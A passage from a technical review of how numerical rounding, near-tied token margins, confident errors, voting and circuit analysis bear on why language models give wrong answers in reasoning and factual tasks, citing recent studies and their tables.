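*Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?* (Yuan, Li and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of adding 0.0016, 0.0027 and 1 in BF16, where the next number after 1 is about 1.0078. If the two small numbers are added first, they make 0.0043, which is just over half the gap between 1 and 1.0078, so the total rounds up to 1.0078. If 0.0016 and 1 are added first, the sum rounds back to 1, and adding 0.0027 then changes nothing. In FP32, both orders give the same result.

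A model computes each logit by adding up thousands of products. The software chooses the order of the additions based on the size of the job, and the order affects the rounding. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, a 2025 article from the AI company Thinking Machines, explains why users see this as randomness. A server processes several users' prompts together in a batch, and the size of the batch depends on how busy the server is. Repeating the same batch gives exactly the same result. The type and number of graphics processors (GPUs) can also affect the rounding.

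### When rounding changes a token

Suppose the leading token has logit z₁ and a rival has z₂, and a different setup changes these by δ₁ and δ₂. The rival overtakes the leader if

δ₂ − δ₁ > z₁ − z₂

The right-hand side is the margin. Du, Khan and colleagues (2026) state this condition for every other token in the vocabulary in *Greedy Decoding Is Not Precision-Invariant*, though in practice the runner-up is nearly always the token that overtakes the top one.

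Between 16 and 32, adjacent BF16 numbers are 0.125 apart. Suppose "Matthew" has a logit of 20.125 and "Alexander" has one of 20.000, a margin of one step. If a larger batch lowers "Matthew" by one step and raises "Alexander" by one, "Alexander" leads by 0.125 and the model writes "Alexander". If both rise by two steps, "Matthew" stays ahead. With a margin of 4, the two logits would have to move towards each other by more than 32 steps in total to change the answer.

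Shifts of a few rounding steps are common. *Factorized Context Attention* (2026) tested Qwen3-4B on 225 multiple-choice questions, both in batches of eight and one at a time. Between the two setups, the scores of the answer options shifted by a median of 0.25 and a maximum of 1.75.

Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty (2026), in *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?*, tested which next-token predictions change when texts are batched. They ran Qwen2.5-0.5B in FP16 on ordinary text, first one text at a time and then in batches of 32. Batching changed 62 of 32,640 predictions, all with margins below 0.05. Only 4.3% of all predictions had margins that small. Running the texts one at a time again changed none.

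In a separate comparison of number formats, batching changed 320 predictions in BF16, 45 in FP16 and none in FP32. If batching changes about 1% of tokens, as it did in BF16 here, and the changes are independent, fewer than 1 in 100 texts of 500 tokens would stay the same.

Rounding errors were no larger where the model was uncertain and, if anything, were slightly smaller. Flips therefore cluster at uncertain tokens because the margins between candidates are small there, so rounding is a fair test of how close the candidates are.

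Du and colleagues reached the same conclusion by running models in BF16 and FP16 on the same GPU. For TinyLlama (1.1 billion parameters), 59 of 100 solutions to school mathematics problems differed between the formats. In 30 of the 59, the top two tokens were exactly tied in BF16 where the texts first differed. The accumulated rounding error in the hidden states was about the same whether or not the texts differed.

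They also used the logit lens to see when the model settled on a token. By the second-to-last layer, the token finally chosen already ranked first in 90% of the solutions that agreed, but in only 39% of those that differed. This fits the idea that competition is still unresolved late in the network. Part of the contrast comes from how they chose the positions, though, because a token that ends in a near-tie is unlikely to have had a large lead one layer earlier.

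### How much the solutions vary

*Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (Yuan et al., NeurIPS) reports the largest set of measurements on reasoning problems. Yuan and colleagues ran four models with greedy decoding on AIME 2024, MATH500 (500 mathematics problems) and three levels of the programming benchmark LiveCodeBench. They tested each model in 12 setups, covering every combination of two GPU types, two or four GPUs, and batch sizes of 8, 16 or 32.

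In this table, each cell gives the results for BF16, FP16 and FP32 in that order:

| Model | AIME accuracy, standard deviation in points | AIME solution length, standard deviation in tokens | MATH500 problems with differing solutions |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 9.2 / 5.7 / 0 | 9,190 / 5,990 / 0 | 99.6% / 86.0% / 5.8% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 4.6 / 6.0 / 0 | 9,349 / 7,822 / 0 | 100% / 87.8% / 6.0% |
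| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 1.7 / 0 / 0 | 211 / 48 / 0 | 90.2% / 37.6% / 1.8% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 1.9 / 1.3 / 0 | 119 / 50 / 0 | 77.6% / 36.0% / 9.2% |

The two DeepSeek models are reasoning models, and their accuracy and response length vary most. Yuan and colleagues report that the gap in probability between the top two tokens is often minimal in reasoning models. But these models could also write up to 32,768 tokens, compared with 2,048 for the others, which gives rounding many more chances to change the output. On MATH500 in BF16, the first difference between setups came at token 65 on average for the DeepSeek version of Qwen and at token 104 for the ordinary one. For Llama, it came at token 77 for the DeepSeek version and token 38 for the ordinary one, so the reasoning models don't consistently reach a near-tie sooner.

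Outputs diverge later at higher numerical precision. For the DeepSeek version of Qwen on MATH500, the first difference appeared on average at token 65 in BF16, 395 in FP16 and 1,826 in FP32.

In one BF16 example, the first run gave "know" a probability of 49.75% and "have" 43.91%, a margin of 0.125 logits. The second run gave "have" 46.65% and "know" 46.64%, which is practically a tie. Neither word looks like a mistake. Yuan and colleagues note that a flip may only replace "the" with "that" without changing whether the answer is correct.

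Nearly every MATH500 solution by the DeepSeek version of Qwen changed somewhere when the setup changed in BF16, yet the model's accuracy had a standard deviation of only 1.0 point. On AIME the standard deviation was 9.2 points, which is less than three of the 30 problems. If the model attempted every problem afresh in each setup, with a 45% chance of success each time, the standard deviation would be about 9.1 points. Twelve setups give only a rough estimate, and the six with A100 GPUs had a standard deviation of 5.4 points. Still, changing the setup seems to have an effect similar to a new attempt.

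This limits what we can infer about the flipped token from a changed answer. The model might write "have" instead of "know", continue sensibly for a thousand tokens, and then make a confident error that it would not have made after "know". The near-tie between the two words would have determined which solution the model wrote, but the error itself would not be a near-tie. To show that the flipped word was a forking token, an experimenter would have to resample continuations after each word.

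### Why middling probabilities vary most

In *Beyond Reproducibility* (January 2026), Fu, Martínez and colleagues measured token probabilities directly instead of waiting for a token to change. They ran four models with 8 to 12 billion parameters on four types of processor, in BF16. Each model answered ten exam questions 50 times at each batch size, alongside other questions. They compared probabilities only up to the first token at which any run differed, so that every prediction followed the same text.

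Probabilities between 0.2 and 0.8 varied substantially from run to run, while those near 0 or 1 hardly moved. The logits varied by similar amounts throughout, so the difference comes from the softmax function. With two candidates, a small change in the margin changes the leader's probability p by roughly

p(1 − p) × change in margin

A change of 0.1 in a token's logit moves a probability of 50% by 2.5 percentage points, but one of 98% by only 0.2 points. This holds for any model and any task, so it is not evidence that reasoning involves many near-ties. However, recording the probabilities from a single run may be enough to identify which tokens are vulnerable to rounding.

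Fu and colleagues found that larger batches made the probabilities vary more, whereas Yuan and colleagues found the opposite. The effect of batch size probably depends on the details of the software. Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty found that the typical size of the disturbance changed by only 3% between batches of 2 and 64, but vanished at certain text lengths.

### Changes in both directions

If near-ties were mainly a source of errors, disturbing them should correct more answers than it spoils. Yuan and colleagues give the accuracy of DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B in six of the setups, all with A100 GPUs. FP32 is close to a version without rounding noise:

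| Benchmark | FP32, average | BF16, average | BF16, lowest and highest |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 43.3% | 45.6% | 36.7%, 53.3% |
| MATH500 | 86.8% | 86.7% | 85.4%, 88.6% |
| LiveCodeBench, easy | 73.5% | 72.7% | 69.8%, 74.2% |
| LiveCodeBench, medium | 30.4% | 28.9% | 27.2%, 32.0% |
| LiveCodeBench, hard | 5.3% | 6.2% | 5.7%, 7.3% |

BF16 is slightly better on two benchmarks and slightly worse on three. With random sampling, averaged over 64 attempts at each AIME problem, this model scored 54.9% in BF16 and 54.4% in FP32, while the DeepSeek version of Llama scored 42.7% in BF16 and 43.9% in FP32. Rounding noise therefore does not consistently help or harm accuracy.

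Averages can't show how many individual answers changed, because gains and losses cancel out. Du and colleagues counted them for Qwen2.5-3B on 100 school mathematics problems:

| | Right in FP16 | Wrong in FP16 |
|---|---|---|
| Right in BF16 | 18 | 9 |
| Wrong in BF16 | 10 | 63 |

Almost exactly as many answers changed from right to wrong as from wrong to right, and the model's accuracy was 27% in one number format and 28% in the other. The text differed for 82 of the 100 problems, but this usually didn't affect whether the answer was right. On Llama-3.2-3B, which solved 66% of the problems with its intended prompt format, only 2% of the answers changed between right and wrong.

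Changing Qwen2.5-3B from BF16 to FP16 corrected 14% of its wrong answers but made 33% of its right answers wrong, which suggests that the right answers were more fragile. The comparison is somewhat biased against the competition hypothesis, because a problem usually has one right answer and many wrong ones, so a wrong solution that changes may lead to another wrong answer. But the result does not support the idea that near-ties are specific to failed solutions.

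Near-ties clearly occur in multi-step reasoning and can determine whether the final answer is right, but this doesn't show that they cause most errors. In FP32, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B failed on the same 17 AIME problems in all six setups. Some of those failures may include a near-tie that went the wrong way every time, but consistent failure across setups isn't enough to tell that apart from a confident mistake. Rounding shifts of the usual size also can't reverse larger leads, such as the estimated lead of almost 4 logits for Qwen2.5-7B's wrong names in the coin-flip problems.

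Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty tried to remove near-ties through training. They penalised small models whenever the top token led the runner-up by less than a set margin, whichever of the two was correct. On school mathematics problems, this cut the number of flips by 35% and the share of solutions that changed with batch size from 53.8% to 38.1%. Accuracy fell by 1.3 to 2.9 points, and fell further with larger margins. Greater consistency would not be expected to improve accuracy if near-ties are about as likely to preserve a right answer as to produce a wrong one.

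## How confident models are when they are wrong

Rounding can reveal a near-tie by reversing it, but a wrong answer that survives rounding could lead by half a logit or by twenty. Measuring how confident models are in their wrong answers is a more direct test of whether most errors are close calls. If they are, wrong answers should lead by small margins.

### Facts that a model knows but gets wrong

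If a model never learned a fact, a confident wrong answer reveals little about competition, because the correct answer may not have been a candidate. Simhi, Itzhak and colleagues (2025), in *Trust Me, I'm Wrong*, therefore looked only at trivia questions that a model could answer. They call its confident errors on these questions CHOKE, for "Certain Hallucinations Overriding Known Evidence". They found them in three steps:

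1. Ask each question six times after three solved examples, once with greedy decoding and five times at temperature 0.5. The model counts as knowing the answer if it is right every time.
2. Ask again with a different introduction, using greedy decoding, and keep the questions that the model now gets wrong. In one introduction, a child asks for help with a school project. In another, two students called Alice and Bob take a test, and the text contains a few deliberate spelling mistakes.
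3. Measure the model's certainty in three ways: the probability of the first token of the answer, the difference in probability between the top two tokens, and semantic entropy, which is low when repeated answers mean the same thing.

They then chose the threshold that best separates wrong answers from right ones:

T = the value of t that minimises (wrong answers with certainty above t) + (right answers with certainty below t)

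The sample had equal numbers of right and wrong answers. With the natural proportions, in which errors are rare, the threshold was lower and more errors counted as certain.

With the child's introduction, about 20% of Mistral-7B's errors exceeded its threshold, a probability of 0.5. Across the other models and measures, the share was between 10% and 40%.

A wrong token can have a probability above 0.5 and still be nearly tied with the correct one. If the wrong token is at 51% and the correct one at 48%, the margin is only 0.06 logits. A wrong token at 40% falls below the 0.5 threshold, but it leads by 3 logits if the next most likely token is at 2%. The instruction-tuned version of Mistral gives clearer evidence. In about 20% of its errors, the wrong token had a probability of at least 0.9, so it led every other token by at least 2.2 logits.

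The introductions about the child and the students are also rather odd. Simhi, Gekhman and colleagues (2025), in *HACK*, repeated the test with 56 more natural prompts, such as a request for a clear and accurate answer. With ten of these prompts, three models got between 4% and 11% of the questions they knew wrong. Across all 56 prompts, six models and the three measures, between 9% and 43% of such errors were certain. These are the shares for Mistral:

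| Measure of certainty | Mistral, TriviaQA | Mistral, Natural Questions | Instruction-tuned Mistral, TriviaQA | Instruction-tuned Mistral, Natural Questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of first token | 17.6% | 39.6% | 22.4% | 28.7% |
| Lead over second token | 18.1% | 42.1% | 21.8% | 27.2% |
| Semantic entropy | 11.2% | 20.0% | 22.8% | 31.2% |

The second row comes closest to testing margins, and its shares are almost the same as the first row's. So the confident errors in the first row are probably not near-ties between two tokens that share most of the probability.

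Measuring only the first token can still exaggerate confidence in a wrong answer. Gemma-2-9B changed its answer to one question from "pentahedron" to "pentagon". If both words begin with the same token, a high probability for that token doesn't mean the model was confident in the wrong word. Semantic entropy avoids this problem, and for the original Mistral it gives lower shares.

The percentages also cover only a small part of the models' errors. On TriviaQA, Mistral failed all six attempts on 7,650 questions, but with a natural prompt it failed on only about 770 of the 15,493 counted as known. If 17.6% of those 770 failures were certain, confident errors about known facts made up less than 2% of all its errors. The 9% to 43% range therefore doesn't show how confident the models were in most of their wrong answers.

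### What a change of wording can do

Passing the knowledge test doesn't require a large margin either. With two candidates, a correct answer that leads by only 1 logit will be chosen in all five samples at temperature 0.5 about half the time. Some "known" answers may therefore have a fairly small lead that a new prompt reverses.

The confident errors need an explanation other than a near-tie. If a slight change in scores had reversed a near-tie, the wrong answer would be only slightly ahead. These wrong answers lead clearly, so the new wording must have changed the scores substantially. Rewording can evidently reverse a large lead as well as a small one, which weakens the main evidence that answers to the two-hop questions were nearly tied, namely that rewording often changed which answer scored higher.

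The confident errors also recur on the same questions. For pairs of prompts, Simhi and colleagues took the questions that produced a confident error with at least one prompt and measured the share that did so with both. For Mistral on Natural Questions, this share was 40.6%, compared with 13.6% for random sets of the same size drawn from its known-fact errors. The researchers conclude that these errors are not noise. This overlap is what one would expect if the measured confidence reflects real differences in margin, because a wide margin should survive a change of wording more often than a narrow one.

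Larger models don't seem to have smaller margins when they are wrong. Gemma-2 27B was about as confident in its errors as Gemma-2 9B, and sometimes slightly more so.

### Uncertainty across a whole solution

Answering a trivia question involves no written steps. In long step-by-step problems, Li and colleagues found higher entropy at the first wrong token than at correct tokens of the same kind. Two 2026 studies of complete solutions seem to show the opposite.

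Xu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *THINKROUTER*, studied Soft Thinking, a method in which the model doesn't commit to one word at each step of its reasoning. The software instead blends the input vectors of the most probable tokens and feeds the result back to the model:

next input = Σ (probability of token v) × (input vector of v)

If "plus" has 60% and "minus" 40%, the model continues from a mixture of the two.

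Xu and colleagues counted a step as low-confidence if the top token's probability was below a threshold, and tried thresholds from 0.1 to 0.95. They tested Qwen3-8B and gpt-oss-20b on graduate-level science questions and programming problems. In most cases, solutions that ended in a wrong answer had a smaller share of low-confidence steps than solutions that ended in a right one. The difference was clearest for thresholds between 0.4 and 0.9.

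ThinkRouter is based on the hypothesis that blending incompatible continuations adds noise, which builds up until the model gives a poorly supported answer with high confidence. It therefore picks a single token when the model's confidence is low and blends tokens only when confidence is high. This raised Qwen3-8B's average accuracy on three mathematics and science benchmarks from 74.3% to 80.5%, and increased the share of low-confidence steps. Switching between the two modes at random raised accuracy to 76.4%, about a third of the improvement.

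This explanation can't apply to the errors in Li and colleagues' experiments, because the models there wrote ordinary text. The share of low-confidence steps also depends on a solution's length, and Xu and colleagues note that wrong solutions are generally longer. A model that repeats itself for hundreds of tokens, predicting each one easily, will have a smaller share of uncertain steps even if it faced just as many difficult choices.

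The low-confidence steps in the inspected examples were mostly connecting words such as "but" and "alternatively", verbs such as "verify", and mathematical symbols. Correct solutions may therefore have a larger share of these steps partly because the model reconsiders more often.

### The most unstable step

Chen, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *I May Not Have Articulated Myself Clearly*, looked for the moment at which a model "loses the thread". They used only the 50 most probable tokens at each step and defined

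instability at step t = JSD(pₜ, pₜ₋₁) + entropy(pₜ)

The Jensen–Shannon divergence (JSD) measures how much the token probabilities changed since the previous step. It is zero if they didn't change and 0.693 if the two steps have no candidate tokens in common. Each solution's score is its highest instability at any step.

The test covered six Llama and Qwen models, with 0.5 to 8 billion parameters, and 1,319 school mathematics problems. In a random pair of one wrong and one right solution, the wrong one has the higher peak 64% to 71% of the time, depending on the model, compared with 50% by chance.

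Nearly all of this comes from the entropy. On 300 problems with Llama-3.2-1B, the combined score ranked such pairs correctly 66% of the time, compared with 65% for the highest entropy alone and 51% for the largest divergence alone. The measure therefore mostly reflects how uncertain the model was at its most uncertain token, which agrees with Li and colleagues' finding.

Chen and colleagues then compared the margins at the peak. They pooled 900 solutions by Llama-3.2-1B, from the same 300 problems at three temperatures. The first column here is the sum of the other two:

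| Solutions | Margin one token earlier | Margin at the peak | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | 2.12 | 0.30 | 1.82 |
| Wrong | 1.50 | 0.45 | 1.05 |

The margin dropped further in the right solutions, mainly because the model had been more confident one token earlier. At the peak, both groups were close to a tie. With only two candidates, the right solutions' margin of 0.30 would mean a split of 57% to 43%, and the failed solutions' margin of 0.45 would mean 61% to 39%. Since the right solutions were even closer to a tie, a near-tie in a failed solution is no evidence that it caused the failure.

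These averages are based on only about 100 correct solutions, because the model solved 9% to 12% of the problems. In another run, it solved 43% of the full test set. The main experiments stopped each solution after 128 new tokens, which may explain part of the difference. If so, some of the "wrong" solutions were unfinished, and their peaks are weak evidence about reasoning errors.

Chen and colleagues argue that the timing of the peak matters because an early peak leaves more of the solution in which the model can recover. In a separate set of 100 solutions, 46% were right when the peak came in the first quarter and 14% when it came in the second half, though only 14 solutions peaked that late. The pattern was similar when they looked for the peak only in the first 50 tokens, so differences in length are less likely to explain it.

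On ReClor, a set of logical reasoning questions, the relationship reversed, and right answers had higher peaks than wrong ones. The model got only 8 of 300 questions right, so the size of the reversal is very uncertain. Chen and colleagues attribute the reversal to errors that their measure can't detect because the model made them without any sign of instability.

### How the measurements fit together

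These results are compatible because they measure different things. Li and colleagues compared a wrong token with correct tokens of the same kind, Chen and colleagues took the highest value in each solution, and Xu and colleagues took a share of all steps. Suppose two solutions look like this (the numbers are invented):

| Solution | Tokens | Low-confidence tokens | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | 200 | 20 | 10% |
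| Wrong | 400 | 24 | 6% |

If the first error is one of the 24, the entropy there is well above the average for either solution. The wrong solution still has a smaller share of uncertain tokens but more of them in total, so it has more chances to reach a very high entropy peak.

Averaging entropy over a long solution can almost completely hide the entropy at a single token. *When Self-Consistency Backfires* (Bahuguna, 2026) measured this in solutions averaging 602 tokens. Leaving out the answer token changed a solution's average entropy by only 0.0005 nats, although the entropy at that token differed from the whole-solution average by 0.1695 nats. A whole-solution average therefore can't show whether the decisive choice was close. None of these studies checked whether the second most likely token at an uncertain point was the correct continuation.

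### When voting strengthens a wrong answer

One can also measure closeness across many attempts at the same question. In self-consistency, a model attempts a problem several times, and its most common answer is the final one. If wrong answers were bad luck in sampling, taking more samples should correct them.

Shen and Yao (2026), in *Not All Test-Time Compute Is Evidence*, describe when this works with a quantity they call the truth margin:

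truth margin = p − κ(1 − p)

Here p is the probability that one attempt is right, and κ is the share of wrong attempts that give the most common wrong answer. The truth margin is therefore the expected vote share of the correct answer minus that of the most common wrong answer, whereas the margins discussed so far are differences in token scores. If attempts are independent, adding votes tends to help the correct answer win when the truth margin is positive and the most common wrong answer win when it is negative.

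Suppose a model is right in 40% of its attempts at each of two questions. The last two columns are approximate:

| Question | Correct answer | Main wrong answer | Other answers | Truth margin | Vote is right, 64 attempts | Vote is right, 256 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Errors concentrated | 40% | 48% | 12% | −0.08 | 25% | 9% |
| Errors spread out | 40% | 30% | 30% | +0.10 | 83% | 97% |

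In the first question, 80% of the wrong attempts give the same answer, so κ is 0.8 and the truth margin is 0.40 − 0.8 × 0.60, or −0.08. The correct answer trails by only 8 percentage points on average, but with enough votes it loses almost every time. In the second question, the wrong attempts split their votes, so the correct answer usually wins even though most attempts are wrong.

Shen and Yao found that when a vote of 20 attempts at a question was wrong, the wrong attempts agreed with each other more than uniform guessing would produce. On many of these questions, all the wrong attempts gave the same answer. Agreement was higher in larger models and in models trained for reasoning.

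Bahuguna measured how often voting does harm. Qwen2.5-7B answered 198 graduate-level science questions 64 times each at temperature 0.7. On 56.6% of the questions, a vote of all 64 answers was less likely to be right than a single attempt. For Llama-3-8B, the figure was 65.7%. Voting still raised average accuracy slightly, from 34.2% to 36.9% for Qwen, because the gains on some questions were large.

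So on most of these questions, a single sample had some chance of being correct, and voting reduced that chance. But the counts alone don't show how much more common the wrong answer was. Even on the questions where Qwen's attempts agreed most, the most common answer was right only 52.5% of the time. On many of the questions where it was wrong, the model reached the same wrong answer again and again, so no word it was likely to draw would have led it to the correct one.

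### The margin at the final answer

Bahuguna also measured the margin at the token where Qwen2.5-7B writes the letter of its chosen option. The margin is the log-probability of that letter minus that of the most probable other letter. The provider returned only the five most probable tokens at each position, so some of the margins are lower bounds.

Among attempts that disagreed with the most common answer to their question, the median margin was still at least 20.4 nats, or odds of about 700 million to 1, and at least 75.5% had a margin above 10 nats. Some of these attempts were right, because the most common answer was often wrong. But each question has at most one right letter, so when the model gave different letters in different attempts, each with near-total confidence, at least one of those answers was wrong.

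The text before the answer letter largely determines which letter the model chooses, just as writing the year 2021 led to the answer Queen Elizabeth. The margin between answer letters therefore doesn't show how close the decision was when the reasoning turned toward that answer.

The margin also does not distinguish right from wrong attempts at the same question. Across all questions, the margin exceeded 10 nats more often in right attempts than in wrong ones, by 5.9 percentage points. When Bahuguna compared attempts at the same question, the margin exceeded 10 nats 1.4 points less often in right attempts, a difference well within the margin of error.

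A confident final answer letter therefore doesn't refute the closeness claim. Attempts at these questions start from the same prompt and end with different answers, so they must have diverged at earlier words that each had a realistic chance of being sampled. Closeness should be tested at those words, though where an error actually occurred, the correct continuation may still have been much less likely than the wrong one.

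### How many errors could be close calls

The share of errors that near-ties could explain differs widely between tasks. Between 58% and 89% of Mistral's errors about known facts fell below the certainty threshold, depending on the dataset and the measure. At most about a fifth of Qwen2.5-7B's wrong names in the coin-flip problems could have been near-ties, but Phi-3's average entropies are compatible with a much larger share. The typical lead in Phi-4's sign errors was nearly 18 logits, so few of them are likely to have been near-ties.

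These figures are closer to upper limits than to estimates. An uncertain error supports the competition explanation only if the correct answer was one of the leading candidates. *HACK* measured the gap between the top two tokens but did not identify the second. When the top token for the location of the Java Trench was "Pacific", the second could have been "Indian", which is correct, or "Atlantic", which is also wrong.

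Some confident errors could still result from a contest that was close earlier in the network. Suppose a wrong answer leads the correct one by 0.2 logits at layer 15, and each of the next ten layers adds 1 logit to the lead of whichever answer is ahead. The final margin is 10.2 logits. A shift of 0.3 logits toward the correct answer at layer 15 would have reversed the result, but reversing it at the output would take a shift of more than 10. A wrong answer that already led by 9 logits at layer 15 could produce the same final margin, so the output alone can't show whether the contest was ever close.

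In one experiment in *HACK*, Simhi and colleagues took the average output of 48 attention heads on right answers, subtracted the average on wrong ones, and added a multiple of the difference while the model answered. This corrected 13% to 21% of errors about facts the model knew, compared with 5% to 7% of errors on questions it had always failed. The correct answer was therefore easier to recover when the model knew it. But most of the errors about known facts remained, and the percentages include both confident and hesitant errors, so they don't show whether the confident ones were recoverable.

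The second experiment used a simple classifier trained to detect errors from the residual stream at layer 15. Methods based on the model's certainty did much worse on confident errors than on errors in general, but the classifier did almost equally well on both. The middle layers therefore contain information about these errors that the model's confidence doesn't reveal. But the classifier may have learned which kinds of question the model tends to get wrong, so its success isn't evidence that the correct answer was present.

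A model can also replace a correct answer with a confident wrong one as it writes. Shen and Yao describe a model asked for the minimum of (x³ + 2y³ + 4z³)/(xyz) for positive x, y and z. Partway through its reasoning, the model gave the correct answer, 6, with a probability that rounds to 100%, but it finished with 7.

Qwen3-8B also had to choose between its midway and final answers when the two differed. On a set of story-based reasoning problems, it never chose the midway answer when only that one was right. It assigned its wrong choices an average probability that rounded to 100%. In these cases, the correct answer had been a strong candidate at one point in the text and had almost no chance at a later one, but the two answers were not necessarily close in probability at either point.

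The CHOKE questions are useful for finding competition between answers that is resolved inside the network, because the same model answers the same question correctly with one prompt and wrongly but confidently with another. An experimenter could copy internal vectors from the successful run into the failed one, layer by layer, and use the logit lens to compare the correct answer with unrelated answers of the same type. If the correct answer ranked clearly above the unrelated ones at a middle layer of the failed run, and a small change there restored it, the confident output would be the result of close competition earlier in the network. If it never rose above them, the second prompt had probably kept the model from recalling the fact at all.

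## Whether circuits found on correct answers also explain wrong ones

A circuit is a small set of a model's components, and the connections between them, that researchers believe produces a particular behaviour. Researchers usually look for circuits using examples the model gets right. To explain an error as competition between candidate reasoning trajectories, they also need to find the components that produce the wrong candidate, and a search based on correct answers may miss them.

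### How researchers find and score a circuit

*Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022) describes one of the best-known circuits, found by studying sentences that introduce two people and then repeat one of the names. If Mary and John visit a shop and John hands someone a drink, the sentence should end with "Mary". GPT-2 small scores the correct name above the repeated one 99.3% of the time, by an average of 3.56 logits.

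Wang and colleagues worked backwards from the output. They replaced one head's signal at a time with its value on a sentence containing three unrelated names, found the heads whose replacement changed the margin most, and then looked for the heads that influenced those. The resulting circuit has 26 heads. Some detect that "John" appears twice, inhibition heads steer attention away from "John", and name movers copy the remaining name to the output. Two heads in the circuit lower the correct name's score.

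To score a circuit, researchers replace the output of everything outside it, often with averages, and see how much of the model's performance survives:

faithfulness = (M_circuit − M_empty) / (M_model − M_empty)

M is the average lead of the correct answer over its rival, and M_empty is that lead when every component has been replaced. *MIB* (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark for circuit-finding methods, uses this formula and advises that a model should generally perform a task well for the analysis to be meaningful. Similarly, *Where Animacy Lives in Large Language Models* (2026) searched for circuits on 500 high-margin examples that the models got right, and the *CircuitKIT* (2026) software toolkit checks that a model is right often enough before a search begins.

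A faithfulness score averaged over mostly correct answers is weak evidence that a circuit explains the errors. If a model is right 99% of the time, a circuit that always gave the correct name would match its output on 99% of prompts without reproducing any of its errors. *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?* (2026) found another way faithfulness can mislead. In some cases, a circuit scored higher than one with a known mechanism, despite reproducing much less of the model's behaviour.

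### Agreement on right and wrong answers

In *Rethinking Circuit Evaluation* (September 2026), Zhang, Geng and colleagues tested whether circuits make the same mistakes as the models they come from. They recorded the whole model's highest-scoring answer on each prompt, separated right answers from wrong ones, and counted how often the circuit alone gave the same answer in each group. When the model was wrong, the circuit had to give the same wrong answer to count as a match.

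| Task | Model | Possible answers | Test prompts | Errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Name of the recipient | GPT-2 small | 2 | 100,000 | 884 |
| Next argument in Python documentation | Four-layer model with attention only | 14 | 10,000 | 3,536 |
| Easier science questions | Llama-3.1 8B | 4 | 1,188 | 91 |
| | Gemma-2 2B | 4 | 1,188 | 261 |
| Harder science questions | Llama-3.1 8B | 4 | 586 | 122 |
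| | Gemma-2 2B | 4 | 586 | 237 |
| | Qwen-2.5 0.5B | 4 | 586 | 271 |
| Subtraction | Llama-3.1 8B | 100 | 1,000 | 56 |

For the names task, Zhang and colleagues used the 26-head circuit and circuits from three automated methods, ACDC, EAP-IG and Edge Pruning. The automated methods were set to match the model's full output probabilities, so their objective did not favor correct answers.

When the replacements were averages, these circuits matched 97.3% to 99.5% of GPT-2's right answers but only 11.4% to 41.7% of its wrong ones. The 26-head circuit had a faithfulness of 0.956 but reproduced only 15.2% of the errors, while choosing randomly between the two names would reproduce about half.

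On the other 85% of errors, the 26 heads gave the correct name. This is good evidence for coexistence, because part of the model could identify the right answer when the whole model got it wrong. But the share depends on the replacement values. When the researchers used values from another sentence instead of averages, the circuit reproduced 40.6% of the errors, but its agreement on right answers fell to 91.2%.

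The rarity of errors during the search only partly explains why circuits reproduce wrong answers less well than right ones. For Gemma on the harder science questions, 38.4% of the examples used to find the circuit were errors, but a circuit with 1% of the model's connections preserved 80.3% of the right answers and only 54.4% of the wrong ones. On the names task, giving errors half the total weight in an ACDC search raised the circuit's agreement with the full model on errors from 9.3% to 37.0%, but lowered agreement on right answers from 98.7% to 91.0%.

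### Pairing right and wrong answers with the same margin

A circuit approximates the model, so its scores will differ slightly from the model's, and small differences can reverse a near-tie. If the top two scores tend to be closer for errors than for right answers, circuits will reproduce errors less often for that reason alone. To control for this, Zhang and colleagues paired each error with a right answer whose gap between the top two scores in the whole model was within 0.1 logit of the error's, using each right answer only once.

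If the gap disappeared after matching, closeness would be enough to explain it, and the errors would not be evidence of a missing component. If the gap remained, the omitted components must have pushed the model towards the wrong answers.

Suppose the correct name leads by 0.5 logits on one prompt and trails by 0.5 on another. If omitting components from the circuit adds only random noise, the circuit is equally likely to reverse either result. But if those components had shifted the difference by 1 logit toward the wrong name, omitting them leaves the correct name ahead by 1.5 on the first prompt and 0.5 on the second, so the circuit reproduces the model's correct answer but not its error.

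Neither result would show that errors are close calls, since the method can pair large margins as well as small ones. These are the agreement rates with averages as replacements:

| Task | Circuit | Right answers | Wrong answers | Right, matched | Wrong, matched |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Names | 26 heads | 99.5% | 15.2% | 94.9% | 14.8% |
| | ACDC | 97.3% | 11.8% | 91.1% | 11.3% |
| | EAP-IG | 99.1% | 41.7% | 81.9% | 42.4% |
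| | Edge Pruning | 98.3% | 11.4% | 93.0% | 11.1% |
| Python documentation | 8 heads, found by hand | 77.1% | 35.8% | 72.9% | 35.8% |
| | ACDC, 129 connections | 67.7% | 53.3% | 61.6% | 53.3% |
| | ACDC, 52 connections | 74.8% | 37.2% | 71.1% | 37.2% |
| | EAP-IG | 65.6% | 69.4% | 56.7% | 69.4% |

Most of the gap between right answers and errors remained on the names task after matching, which kept 805 of the 884 errors. It ranged from 21.6 to 88.2 percentage points across all circuits and types of replacement. The gap also persisted in most of the Python tests, though EAP-IG reproduced errors better than right answers with two of the three types of replacement.

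Closeness explains more on the science questions. For Llama on the harder set, a circuit with 2% of the connections agreed with 80.0% of all right answers, but with only 46.7% of the matched right answers and 54.9% of the matched errors. But for Gemma on the easier set, gaps of 15 to 21 points remained after matching at three circuit sizes.

On subtraction, only 20 of the 56 errors could be matched with a correct answer that had a similar margin. Each matched error counts for 5 percentage points, and a result near 50% would have a margin of error of about 22 points, so we can conclude little from this test. The 36 unmatched errors suggest that right and wrong answers have rather different margins on this task. That would fit the closeness claim if the errors have the smaller margins.

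### Restoring the heads behind the errors

A remaining gap means that components outside the circuit contribute to the errors, but there could be a few of them or hundreds. To find out, Zhang and colleagues added heads back to the 26-head circuit, each at a specific position in the sentence, and kept those that helped the circuit reproduce more errors without losing many right answers.

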